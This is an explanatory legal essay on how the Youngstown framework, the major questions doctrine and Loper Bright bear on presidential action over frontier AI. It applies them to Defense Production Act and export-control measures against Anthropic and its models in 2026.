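# Youngstown and presidential power over AI: major questions, Loper Bright and congressional silence

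## What is the Youngstown framework, and why apply it to AI?

The Youngstown framework is a method for judging whether a US president has the legal power to take a particular action. It comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson set out the framework in a concurrence, an opinion in which he voted with the majority but gave his own reasons. Under his framework, the president's chance of winning in court depends heavily on whether Congress has authorized the action, forbidden it, or done neither.

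Writers on AI policy have applied the Youngstown framework because presidents have begun to act on frontier models (the most capable AI models available at a given time), while Congress has passed no general law about them.

### The steel seizure

Late in 1951, the steel companies and the steelworkers' union could not agree on new contracts. The United States was fighting in Korea, and nearly every weapon it made needed steel. A federal wage board proposed terms, which the union accepted and the companies rejected, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the deadline, President Truman issued an executive order, a president's written instruction to the executive branch, directing Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running. Truman reported this to Congress the next morning and wrote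 again twelve days later, adding that Congress could reject the seizure, but Congress took no action.

The companies sued. Government lawyers answered that a strike would endanger the nation and that Truman therefore had "inherent power" to prevent it. The government lost in the district court on April 30 and in the Supreme Court on June 2, by six votes to three.

Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." Black found that no statute authorized the seizure, and that the Constitution didn't either, because it gives lawmaking power to Congress. He thought Truman's order resembled a statute because it gave policy reasons in a preamble, set rules for people to follow, and authorized an official to write more rules. Even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without Congress's permission,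 in Black's view Congress had not lost any of its power as a result.

Four of the six justices in the majority relied on narrower grounds. Felix Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but thought the principles "more complicated and flexible" than Black made them sound, and he declined to say what Truman could have done without legislation on the subject. Tom Clark, who voted for the result but didn't join Black's opinion, believed that a president has extensive authority in a grave emergency, except where Congress has laid down a procedure for dealing with it. Congress had already done a good deal, and Harold Burton and Jackson also relied on that.

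The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, already allowed the government to take property under set conditions. The Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed the president to seize a plant whose owner failed to fill a compulsory government order. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either statute. Its lawyers dismissed the DPA's procedure as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Clark added that the DPA let the president seize real property only through ordinary condemnation, the formal process of taking property and paying for it.

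Congress had also rejected a general seizure power in 1947. While drafting the Taft-Hartley Act on labor disputes, the House voted by more than three to one against letting the president seize industries in an emergency. Congress instead authorized court injunctions that could delay a strike for up to eighty days. Truman never sought one. Congress had passed the act over his veto, and Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that it had a reputation as an anti-labor law.

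Congress had given Truman the Defense Production Act (DPA), but he found its terms too slow, acted outside it and lost in court. This history matters for AI because the DPA is one of the statutes lawyers now turn to for presidential power over the technology.

### Jackson's three categories

Jackson had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general and knew how convenient undefined power is to a president's lawyers. He called his scheme "somewhat over-simplified." It depends on a distinction between delegated and independent power. Delegated power is what a statute grants to the president or an agency, such as the authority to seize a plant that ignores a compulsory order. Independent power is what the president holds directly from the Constitution, such as the power to pardon or to command the armed forces. Jackson treated the president's total power almost as a sum, in which Congress can add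 to the independent power or, within its own field, subtract from it.

In category one, Congress has expressly or implicitly authorized the act. The president then has independent power plus everything that Congress can delegate. Jackson wrote that if Congress had authorized a seizure, judges would apply "the strongest of presumptions" in its favor and read the president's authority generously, and that a challenger would have a heavy burden of persuasion. If a court still holds the act unconstitutional, it usually means that the federal government as a whole lacks the power.

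In category two, Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. The president can rely only on independent power, but Jackson saw "a zone of twilight" in which president and Congress may share authority, or in which it is uncertain how the Constitution divides it. Congressional inertia may then "enable, if not invite" the president to act alone. Jackson gave no rule for who wins. He expected the result to depend more on "the imperatives of events" than on abstract theories of law, which gives little guidance to a company deciding whether to sue.

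In category three, the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, and presidential power is "at its lowest ebb." The president has only his independent power, minus whatever power Congress has over the same subject. A court can rule for the president only by holding that Congress may not legislate on the matter at all. Few subjects are closed to Congress in this way, and the running of private industry is plainly not one of them.

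Jackson put the steel seizure in category three. He ruled out category one because the government had conceded that no statute authorized the seizure, and category two because Congress had "not left seizure of private property an open field." The DPA, the Selective Service Act and Taft-Hartley each set a policy, and Truman had followed none of them.

The seizure could then rest only on the president's independent power, and Jackson found very little of it. The government's lawyers argued that a president who had sent troops to Korea could seize steel mills to supply them. Jackson thought this the most alarming doctrine the Court could adopt, since a president could then enlarge his power at home by committing forces abroad. He would give the president great latitude to use the armed forces against the outside world, but not when the same power "is turned inward" on a lawful dispute between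 companies and workers. Commanding the military, he wrote, does not also make the president "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants."

Jackson also rejected the argument that an emergency gives the president extra power. The framers of the Constitution knew about emergencies, but apart from a clause on suspending habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court), they gave the government no special powers to meet them. Jackson suspected they had foreseen that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies." His example was Weimar Germany, whose constitution let the president suspend individual rights to protect public order. Governments there used the clause more than 250 times in thirteen years, the last time at Hitler's urging.

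The justices disagreed in 1952 about which category the seizure belonged in because they read the same statutes differently, which exposes a weakness in the scheme. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that no statute prohibited the seizure and that the Taft-Hartley procedure was optional. Congress had appropriated vast sums for weapons that required steel, and Vinson argued that Truman was keeping those programs alive until Congress could decide what to do. Jackson inferred a prohibition from the statutes, while Vinson inferred something close to support.

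### Why apply it to AI?

In 1952, national defense depended on steel, a private industry. Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett stated in an affidavit that 84 percent of the country's output of certain alloy steel went into military goods. Frontier AI is also privately owned, and the armed forces increasingly rely on it. In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, law professor Rozenshtein (2025) reported that the Defense Department had awarded $800 million in AI contracts in July 2025 alone, and that twenty people using Project Maven, its AI system for analyzing video, could now do work that had taken two thousand.

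A president could also claim an emergency. In Rozenshtein's scenario, a foreign adversary uses AI to attack the power grid or the banks. Within hours the president invokes inherent constitutional authority and two statutes that delegate power, the DPA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency. Rozenshtein expects defenders of such moves to argue that the country "can't afford congressional delays" in a race with China. Truman's defenders said much the same about Korea. Vinson complained that the majority had reduced the president to a messenger boy who, in a crisis, could only send Congress a recommendation and wait.

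Jackson's answer to this was that Congress could grant emergency powers quickly and safely. He noted that in 1939 the attorney general had counted ninety-nine statutes that already granted such powers. Congress's record on AI legislation may make the claim about speed hard to believe. But Jackson did not claim that judges could rescue a legislature that will not act, and he wrote that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers."

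Events in 2026 have made the comparison less hypothetical. In June President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which deals with the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described a "chaotic" federal ban that month on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argued that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. By August the administration had reportedly finished a framework for developers of frontier models. It called the framework voluntary and had still not published it by mid-October. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress,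 called the framework voluntary "in name only", and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also called the result a de facto licensing system.

Jackson's method is useful here because it makes the government's lawyers identify the source of the president's authority. Truman's order cited "the Constitution and laws of the United States" together, as executive orders commonly do, and it emerged only in court that no statute was involved. Anyone who sorts an AI order into one of Jackson's categories must first separate constitutional from statutory authority, and determine what power the president would have left if the statute didn't apply. The case is also useful as a precedent that went against a president. Courts usually defer when a president claims an emergency, as Rozenshtein observes, and *Youngstown* is among the few famous exceptions.

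### One order in three categories

To apply the Youngstown categories, a court must first know what Congress authorized, but the categories provide no way to determine that when the statute is old or vague.

In a hypothetical case, a president declares that foreign governments are stealing American AI models and using them to attack the United States. The president then invokes IEEPA to bar anyone from training a model above a certain size without a license from the Commerce Department. An American company partly owned by a foreign investment fund wants to train such a model in Texas.

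The Supreme Court quotes IEEPA in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a case about tariffs. Once the president has declared an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the president may, among other things, regulate or prohibit the use of property in which a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest," and may do so "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise." Congress wrote this in 1977 with foreign assets and foreign trade in mind.

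A judge could read the statute as broadly as possible. The foreign fund's stake is an interest, the company's chips are property, training a model is a use of them, and the statute mentions licenses. On that reading, Congress has authorized the order, so it belongs in category one and the company faces the heavy burden that Jackson described.

Another judge might decide that IEEPA covers only dealings with foreigners, not what an American company computes in Texas. Congress would then have neither granted nor denied this power, which puts the order in Jackson's "zone of twilight." The president would have to rely on independent power, which Jackson thought slight over domestic industry. The company would probably win, but a frightening enough emergency might change that.

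A third judge might treat the requirement of a foreign interest as a deliberate limit. On this reading, Congress gave presidents a strong emergency power over foreign property but confined it to foreign property so that they couldn't use it to run the domestic economy. A president who licenses all large training runs has exceeded that limit, much as Truman bypassed the conditions in the DPA. The order then falls in category three, and the president loses unless Congress itself has no power to regulate the training of AI models, a position few lawyers, if any, would defend.

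The order, the emergency and the company are the same in each version, but the judge's reading of a few words moves the order from the top of Jackson's scale to the bottom. Jackson offered no method for choosing among the readings. He hardly needed one in 1952, because the government had conceded that no statute authorized the seizure of the steel mills.

Administrations now tend to defend presidential actions in court by citing a statute. In the tariff case, the government conceded that the president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime and relied on IEEPA alone. The outcome therefore depended on whether the words "regulate" and "importation" covered tariffs, and six justices held that they did not. In a part of his opinion that two other justices joined, Chief Justice John Roberts quoted Jackson's warnings about emergencies but did not use his categories. Judges now settle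 such disputes over a statute's meaning with rules that came decades after Jackson. The major questions doctrine requires the executive to have clear authorization from Congress to claim powers of vast economic or political significance, and *Loper Bright* (2024) requires judges to find a statute's best reading for themselves.

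## How do the major questions doctrine and Loper Bright change a challenge?

Under Jackson's framework, a president who can point to an act of Congress starts with an advantage. The major questions doctrine takes that advantage away when the president claims a very large power under an unclear statute. *Loper Bright* has less effect on presidents than on agencies because it interprets a statute that governs agencies, not the president.

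### The major questions test

The modern test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base emission limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction." In 2015 the EPA decided that the best system included moving electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Act's words could cover that plan, since burning less coal reduces emissions, but six justices rejected it. The Court required "something more than a merely plausible textual basis" and "clear congressional authorization," in a passage reprinted in Barnett and Blackman's *Constitutional Law* (2022).

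Both the stakes and the statute's history counted against the EPA. Complying with its plan would have cost billions of dollars. The agency had relied on a provision that the Court called a "previously little-used backwater," and Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program.

*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned a statute that let the secretary of education "waive or modify" student loan rules in a national emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Biden administration relied on it for a plan to cancel about $430 billion of debt. Its lawyers argued that courts should read an emergency statute broadly because its purpose was to prepare for unforeseen events. Six justices rejected that argument, which a president would probably make again when using an emergency statute against a sudden danger from AI.

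Neither decision supplies a formula. In the 2026 tariff case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh listed four considerations from the Supreme Court's earlier decisions, and Justice Neil Gorsuch largely accepted the list:

- whether the executive has suddenly found a new power in an old statute
- how earlier administrations read the statute
- whether the action fits the agency's mission and expertise
- whether the wording is vague or marginal

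The federal workplace safety agency failed on several of these when it required vaccination or regular testing for 84 million workers. Its statute dated from 1970, it had never issued such a broad public health rule, and its job was to deal with workplace hazards.

But Congress doesn't have to name the exact power. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court let the government require vaccination of health care workers under a general authority to set safety conditions for health care facilities. A president who used a Cold War statute to require licenses for frontier models would have a harder time, because he or she would be applying an old law to a new problem and almost certainly reading it in an unprecedented way.

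Justice Amy Coney Barrett sees the major questions doctrine as part of reading statutes with common sense, not as a special rule. In *Nebraska* she imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Most people would understand that the parent hadn't authorized the trip, even though it was fun. Barrett thinks a reasonable reader likewise expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself, because the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress.

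Gorsuch objected that the example works only because the babysitter is using someone else's authority. If the other parent had taken the children, nobody would need further permission. He therefore sees the doctrine as a rule about delegated power that deliberately favors the person who delegated it. The disagreement could decide a close case, because Gorsuch would require a clear statement even if the most natural reading favored the president. Barrett would follow the most natural reading and accept "less obvious" clues that Congress had granted the power.

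Law professor Ronald Levin concluded in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, published in The Regulatory Review, that Barrett's support for the doctrine had become "nominal at best." Amar and Mazzone (2026) thought in *The Future of the "Major Questions Doctrine" and Executive Power* that her views and Gorsuch's might be close, since both rely on Congress's constitutional role. Levin's reading seems to fit what Barrett wrote better, because she refused to let that role override the best reading of a statute.

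### Does it bind presidents as well as agencies?

The cases up to 2023 all involved agencies, and lower courts split over whether the doctrine also limits a president. In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to require that federal contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19. He relied on a 1949 statute that lets the president set policies for economical and efficient government purchasing. The administration reasoned that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days.

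In 2022 the federal appeals court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama held that the order was probably unlawful because Congress had not clearly authorized such a broad requirement. In 2023 the appeals court for the western states held that the doctrine did not apply to presidents. It reasoned that the Supreme Court had developed the doctrine to restrain agencies, whereas voters can hold a president accountable. Biden then ended the mandate, the western court vacated its decision as moot, and the Supreme Court never resolved the split.

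Accountability is the best argument for exempting the president from the major questions doctrine. When Congress names the president in a statute, it may want an elected official to have wide discretion. But Congress can grant a power by simple majority and then need two-thirds of each house to take it back over the president's veto. Amar and Mazzone regard this as a reason for courts to be especially careful with presidents. Kavanaugh answered that Congress can also use its control of spending. Amar and Mazzone considered that a clumsy remedy, since a president can do a great deal of damage before the next budget.

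In the tariff case, Chief Justice John Roberts applied the major questions doctrine to President Trump without treating him differently from an agency. Justice Kavanaugh argued for an exemption based on subject matter, not one for presidents in general. An AI company could therefore expect the argument for a general presidential exemption to fail, although no majority opinion has rejected it.

### The tariff decision

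The Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources* on February 20, 2026. Trump had used IEEPA to impose a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of countries. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. The six justices who ruled against the tariffs were Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett, Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson.

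All six justices relied on the ordinary meaning of IEEPA's words. A tariff is a tax, and the government could not identify any statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. Kagan counted nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction in IEEPA's central provision, which combine into 99 powers. Apart from the disputed power to regulate imports, none of them raises revenue. In IEEPA's almost fifty years, no president had used it for tariffs. When Congress did delegate tariff power, it used words such as "duty" and usually limited the rate, the duration or the procedure.

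Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett went on to rely on the major questions doctrine. Roberts pointed to the government's own estimates that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support international agreements worth $15 trillion. He refused to exempt emergency statutes, writing that there is "no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine." Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because the government lost under the ordinary rules of statutory interpretation. Levin noted that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided differently without the doctrine.

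Kavanaugh, who dissented with Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought Congress had authorized the tariffs clearly enough. President Nixon had imposed a 10 percent tariff in 1971, and a court had upheld it under the same words in an earlier statute. Kavanaugh also found it odd that a president could ban all imports from China under IEEPA but could not impose a one-dollar tariff on them.

He argued in the alternative that the doctrine has no place in foreign affairs. He had already taken this position in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about whether Congress had delegated too much power over a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. He wrote in his concurrence that Congress usually wants the president to have flexibility in national security and foreign policy, so courts that demanded special clarity would misread what Congress intended. In the tariff case he supported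 this with a footnote from Jackson's *Youngstown* opinion, where Jackson observed that the strict limits on delegating power over internal affairs don't apply to external affairs.

Gorsuch answered that the source of a power matters more than its subject. In his view, the doctrine does not apply when presidents use only their own constitutional powers, and it may apply with less force when those powers overlap with Congress's, as they do over the armed forces. Tariffs involve no such overlap. He also warned that a foreign affairs exception could cover almost anything, since climate change and pandemics cross borders too.

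Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, reduced Gorsuch's approach to whether the president has any independent power left if the statute fails. Jackson's framework contains the same question. Kavanaugh called Gorsuch's approach "jurisprudentially chaotic," and he could quote Jackson's complaint that lawyers use "inherent" and "independent" without fixed meanings in support.

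### Counting votes in an AI case

A challenger needs five votes. The February opinions suggest how each group of justices might approach an AI order, although no justice has committed to a result.

| Justices | Order aimed at domestic AI development | Order aimed at foreign affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Would require clear authorization, though Barrett may find it more easily | Applied the doctrine to tariffs but left room for other powers |
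| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Would use ordinary interpretation | Would use ordinary interpretation |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Accept the doctrine in domestic cases | Would not apply the doctrine |

If the Court sees the order as domestic, six justices accept the major questions doctrine, so the challenger can lose one of their votes and still win. If the Court sees it as a foreign affairs measure, at most three justices accept the doctrine. The challenger would then need at least two more votes, most likely from Kagan's group, and would have to win them on the statute's ordinary meaning. Kavanaugh made the same count and called the doctrine's future in foreign affairs "at least an open question." Dreeben (2026), in *Constitutional Duels in the Court's Rejection of Trump's Tariffs*, also thought Roberts had left room for the doctrine's six supporters to reunite in a later national security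 case.

The government would therefore try to present an AI order as foreign policy. Kavanaugh's exception would cover a foreign policy measure even if it had "significant domestic ramifications." On his view, a rule for training runs in Texas might qualify if the president adopted it to keep models away from China.

The tariff decision helps AI companies less than its result suggests, because much of the reasoning concerns taxation. Roberts wrote that the case for requiring clarity had "particular force" because the taxing power belongs to Congress, and he left open what the Court would expect for "other powers that implicate foreign affairs." The ordinary meaning of IEEPA also supports an AI order more than it supported tariffs, because the act mentions licenses and prohibitions but never duties. An order that stopped a Chinese company from using an American model would resemble the transaction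 controls that every opinion treated as normal under IEEPA.

An order that required American companies to get a license for training runs would be more vulnerable to challenge. The power to regulate commerce also belongs to Congress, and *Youngstown* left the president very little independent power over domestic industry. Under Gorsuch's approach, the major questions doctrine would then apply fully, even though the order raised no revenue.

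### What *Loper Bright* changed

From 1984 until 2024, courts followed *Chevron* deference, accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). As the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains, the Court held that *Chevron* violated the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which governs how agencies act and how courts review them. Section 706 of the APA requires the reviewing court to decide questions of law.

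*Loper Bright*'s most important premise, according to The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024), is that every statute has a single best meaning, however obscure the text. Judges looking for that meaning may still learn from an agency's interpretation, especially if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept to it since. An agency that first applied a decades-old statute to frontier models last year could claim little respect for its interpretation.

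*Loper Bright* left intact one large area of executive discretion, the decisions that Congress expressly leaves to an agency. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) points out that *Chevron* had never governed such grants of discretion. The court determines how far the grant extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it. If a statute let the Commerce Department license "dangerous software," judges would decide what that phrase means, but if it covered software that "the secretary considers dangerous," they would leave most of the judgment to the secretary.

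Both doctrines now make it harder for an agency to claim power under an unclear statute. Gorsuch observed in the tariff case that *Chevron* had favored delegated power when Congress was unclear, while the major questions doctrine did nearly the opposite. Now that *Loper Bright* has overruled *Chevron*, an unclear statute no longer helps an agency, and it can defeat the agency's claim when the claimed power is large enough.

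The Regulatory Review's *On Direct Exercises of Presidential Power* (2025) notes that the APA does not apply to presidential action because the president is not an agency. *Loper Bright* interprets the APA, so it does not formally control how courts treat a president's own reading of a statute. This may make little difference in practice. In the tariff case, Roberts disclaimed any special competence in economics or foreign affairs but gave Trump's reading of IEEPA no deference.

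### Suing over a president's decision

The APA also gives people a way to sue. If the Commerce Department issues a rule to carry out an AI order, a company can usually challenge the rule under the APA, unless Congress has excluded that kind of review. If the statute gives the final decision to the president, the company needs another way to sue.

*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) narrows that route. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to save the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, which President George H. W. Bush had approved for closure under a 1990 statute on military bases. They said that officials had ignored the statute's procedures and that the president therefore had no authority to accept their recommendations. They presented this as a constitutional claim, arguing that a president who exceeds a statute violates the separation of powers.

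The Supreme Court rejected that step. A president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Otherwise, every statutory dispute would become a constitutional one. The Court distinguished *Youngstown* because Truman's lawyers had conceded that no statute authorized the seizure, whereas Bush had acted under one. It assumed that courts could hear some claims that a president had violated a statute, even outside the APA. But it held that courts could not review a decision that a statute left to the president's discretion, as this statute did.

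In *Youngstown*, the government claimed no statutory authority. Few AI cases will share that feature, because modern administrations nearly always cite a statute. If a company argues that a licensing order for large training runs exceeds IEEPA's foreign-interest limit, that argument belongs in Jackson's category three. Under *Dalton*, however, it is a statutory claim, and the company must show that a court can hear it.

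In August 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington relied on *Dalton* in rejecting a suit by aid organizations over frozen foreign aid. The organizations argued that the president had violated the separation of powers, but the court treated this as a statutory claim that they had no right to bring.

Courts can still review presidential action after *Dalton*. The businesses in the tariff case won on a purely statutory claim, helped by a law that sends tariff disputes to a specialized trade court. A company that objected to a domestic licensing order would more likely sue the official who enforced it, as the steel companies sued Secretary Sawyer.

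### Do these rules displace Jackson's categories?

Defenders of Jackson's framework can reply that *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine do not change a challenge. On this view, courts always had to interpret the statute first, and the two only affect which orders fall in category one. Jackson's analysis still applies to the rest under category two or three. Gorsuch's concurrence supports this reply, since he would adjust the major questions doctrine according to the president's independent power.

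The reply is right about the order of the steps, but it understates how much the first step has changed. Jackson's category one included implied authorization. A court that requires a clear statement will reject many implied grants, most often when the president claims the most power. The burden also moves from the challenger to the president, who must show that Congress clearly granted the power. Even if Jackson's presumption protects an action only after a court has found it authorized, fewer of the largest actions will get that far.

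A court that finds no clear authorization under the major questions doctrine has not found that Congress forbade the action. Roberts could stop there in the tariff case because the government claimed no independent power over tariffs. A government defending an AI order would probably claim independent power based on national defense or foreign affairs. The court would then have to decide whether Congress had been silent or had refused the power, and neither *Loper Bright* nor the major questions doctrine provides a test for that.

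## Do the Defense Production Act and export control law reach frontier AI?

Congress wrote the DPA for wartime production and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) for exports with both civilian and military uses. Neither mentions frontier models, but since 2023 the executive branch has used the statutes to demand reports from AI companies, to threaten one company with compulsory terms, and to force two models off the market. The legal case for these measures weakened as they became more coercive, and the most coercive measure was also the hardest to challenge in court.

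### Reports on large training runs

Title I of the DPA lets the president give companies compulsory orders, and Title VII lets him collect information from them. President Biden relied on Title VII in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. Section 4.2 required companies to tell the government about their training of very large models, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone would need them to run a copy of the model.

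The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports and estimated that at most fifteen companies would have to file them. It never finished the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

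Republicans had called the requirement "overreach" (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Congress passed the DPA to secure supplies for national defense, and critics did not think that purpose included supervising a new technology. But Title VII lets the president collect information to study whether American industry can support national defense, and the Commerce Department has long used it to survey industries.

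A standing duty to report on future products goes further than a survey, and a company could have argued that the government wanted the information to regulate safety. But the requirement would probably have survived, because paperwork for fifteen companies involves much lower stakes than the major questions cases did. No court ruled on it before Trump revoked the order.

### The threat to use Title I

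On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth had directed that, within 180 days, all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use."

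Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which gives the president three different powers over companies:

- **Priority orders.** The president can require a company to fill a defense order before its other orders. The Pentagon does this routinely, including for software. Applied to Claude, it would mean the same service as other customers get, only sooner.
- **Compelled contracts.** The president can require a company to accept a contract that the president finds it capable of performing.
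- **Allocation.** The president can distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense."

The government used its allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. It has otherwise hardly used the power since Korea, according to James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites. Courts have therefore had little chance to rule on its limits.

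The strength of the government's case depends on what it demands. Suppose the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude model without the contractual restrictions. Its lawyers would say the product hasn't changed, because the model has the same weights and abilities. Only the terms of sale are different, and the allocation power expressly lets the president set conditions.

Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service. It doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the Pentagon would be ordering a new product. The DPA doesn't clearly require a company to supply something it doesn't make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have claimed that companies must do so. Baker disagrees, and thinks Congress should have stated that power clearly if it intended to grant it.

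The Commerce Department's DPA regulations give Anthropic some protection. A company may refuse orders for items it doesn't supply or services it doesn't perform, and orders from buyers who won't meet its regular terms of sale. But both protections apply "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise," in Rozenshtein's summary, so the executive branch could remove them. Charlie Bullock, who has also analyzed how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was a "slam dunk." Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power slightly favored the government.

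The major questions doctrine makes that tilt less secure. Broad wording in an emergency statute did not save Biden's student loan plan. The government could reply that the DPA, unlike most statutes in the major questions cases, exists to let the president direct private companies. It could also note that Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth only $200 million. But courts consider the size of the power claimed as well as that of the order. If "conditions" include the purposes for which a customer may use a model, a president could rewrite the usage rules of every AI company that the armed forces want to buy from.

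The government would have a weaker case if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety training, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could argue from the text that the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. Rozenshtein doubted that courts would accept this argument, and compared the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Pentagon would start from a better position than the FBI did, because the DPA expressly grants some power to compel, while the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a statute that fills procedural gaps.

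Forced retraining would also raise a First Amendment question. If a company's decisions about how to train a model are editorial choices, an order to change them may unconstitutionally compel speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some choices made through algorithms are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

A company that received a Title I order would most likely comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, because refusal can bring criminal penalties. Anthropic never had to make that choice. The Pentagon instead labeled it a supply-chain risk, and it is hard to see how Claude could be both too dangerous to have in military systems and so essential to defense that the government needed a DPA order to compel its supply.

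The DPA no longer includes a procedure for taking property. Title II had one, which Truman found too slow in 1952, but Congress let that title expire in 1953. A president who wanted to take over an AI company, and not just give it orders, could not rely on the DPA today.

### The DPA's expiration date

Title I is also temporary. It was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August text for a stopgap funding bill, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to December 11. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. The bill became law on September 2. In early December, the DPA had only days left unless Congress acted again. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reported on November 30 that senators expected another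 temporary funding law, lasting until February or March.

A longer renewal of the Defense Production Act might also change the powers it grants. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which a committee reported in April, would extend the act to 2031 and delete "or appropriate" from the phrase "necessary or appropriate." A president would then have to find that an order was necessary for national defense. The bill would delete the same words from the power to collect information. But it would also let officials speed up purchases of critical technologies by waiving regulations that contain the protections Anthropic would rely on.

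If Title I lapsed, an order based on it would no longer fall within Jackson's category one, regardless of the best reading of "conditions."

### The export directive of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not lawful permanent residents. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access.

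The letter was an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that a particular export now needs a license. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. These letters take effect immediately, without public comment. This one was unprecedented in its breadth because it applied to foreigners of every nationality, everywhere.

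One of the two provisions Commerce cited was a regulation, section 744.22, that lets it require a license where an item might reach military intelligence services. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, this regulation concerns a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. That makes it a poor basis for keeping a model from a Canadian, and Commerce did not explain what military intelligence use it feared.

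The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This fits better because Congress expressly contemplated notices to individual companies. But the provision covers technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Unless some earlier process had identified the models, a challenger could argue that Commerce skipped a condition Congress had set, which is close to Jackson's objection to Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

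### Does answering a prompt release technology?

Commerce can require a license only for an export. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export. The regulations also count releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends a prompt and gets back text. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the user never sees them.

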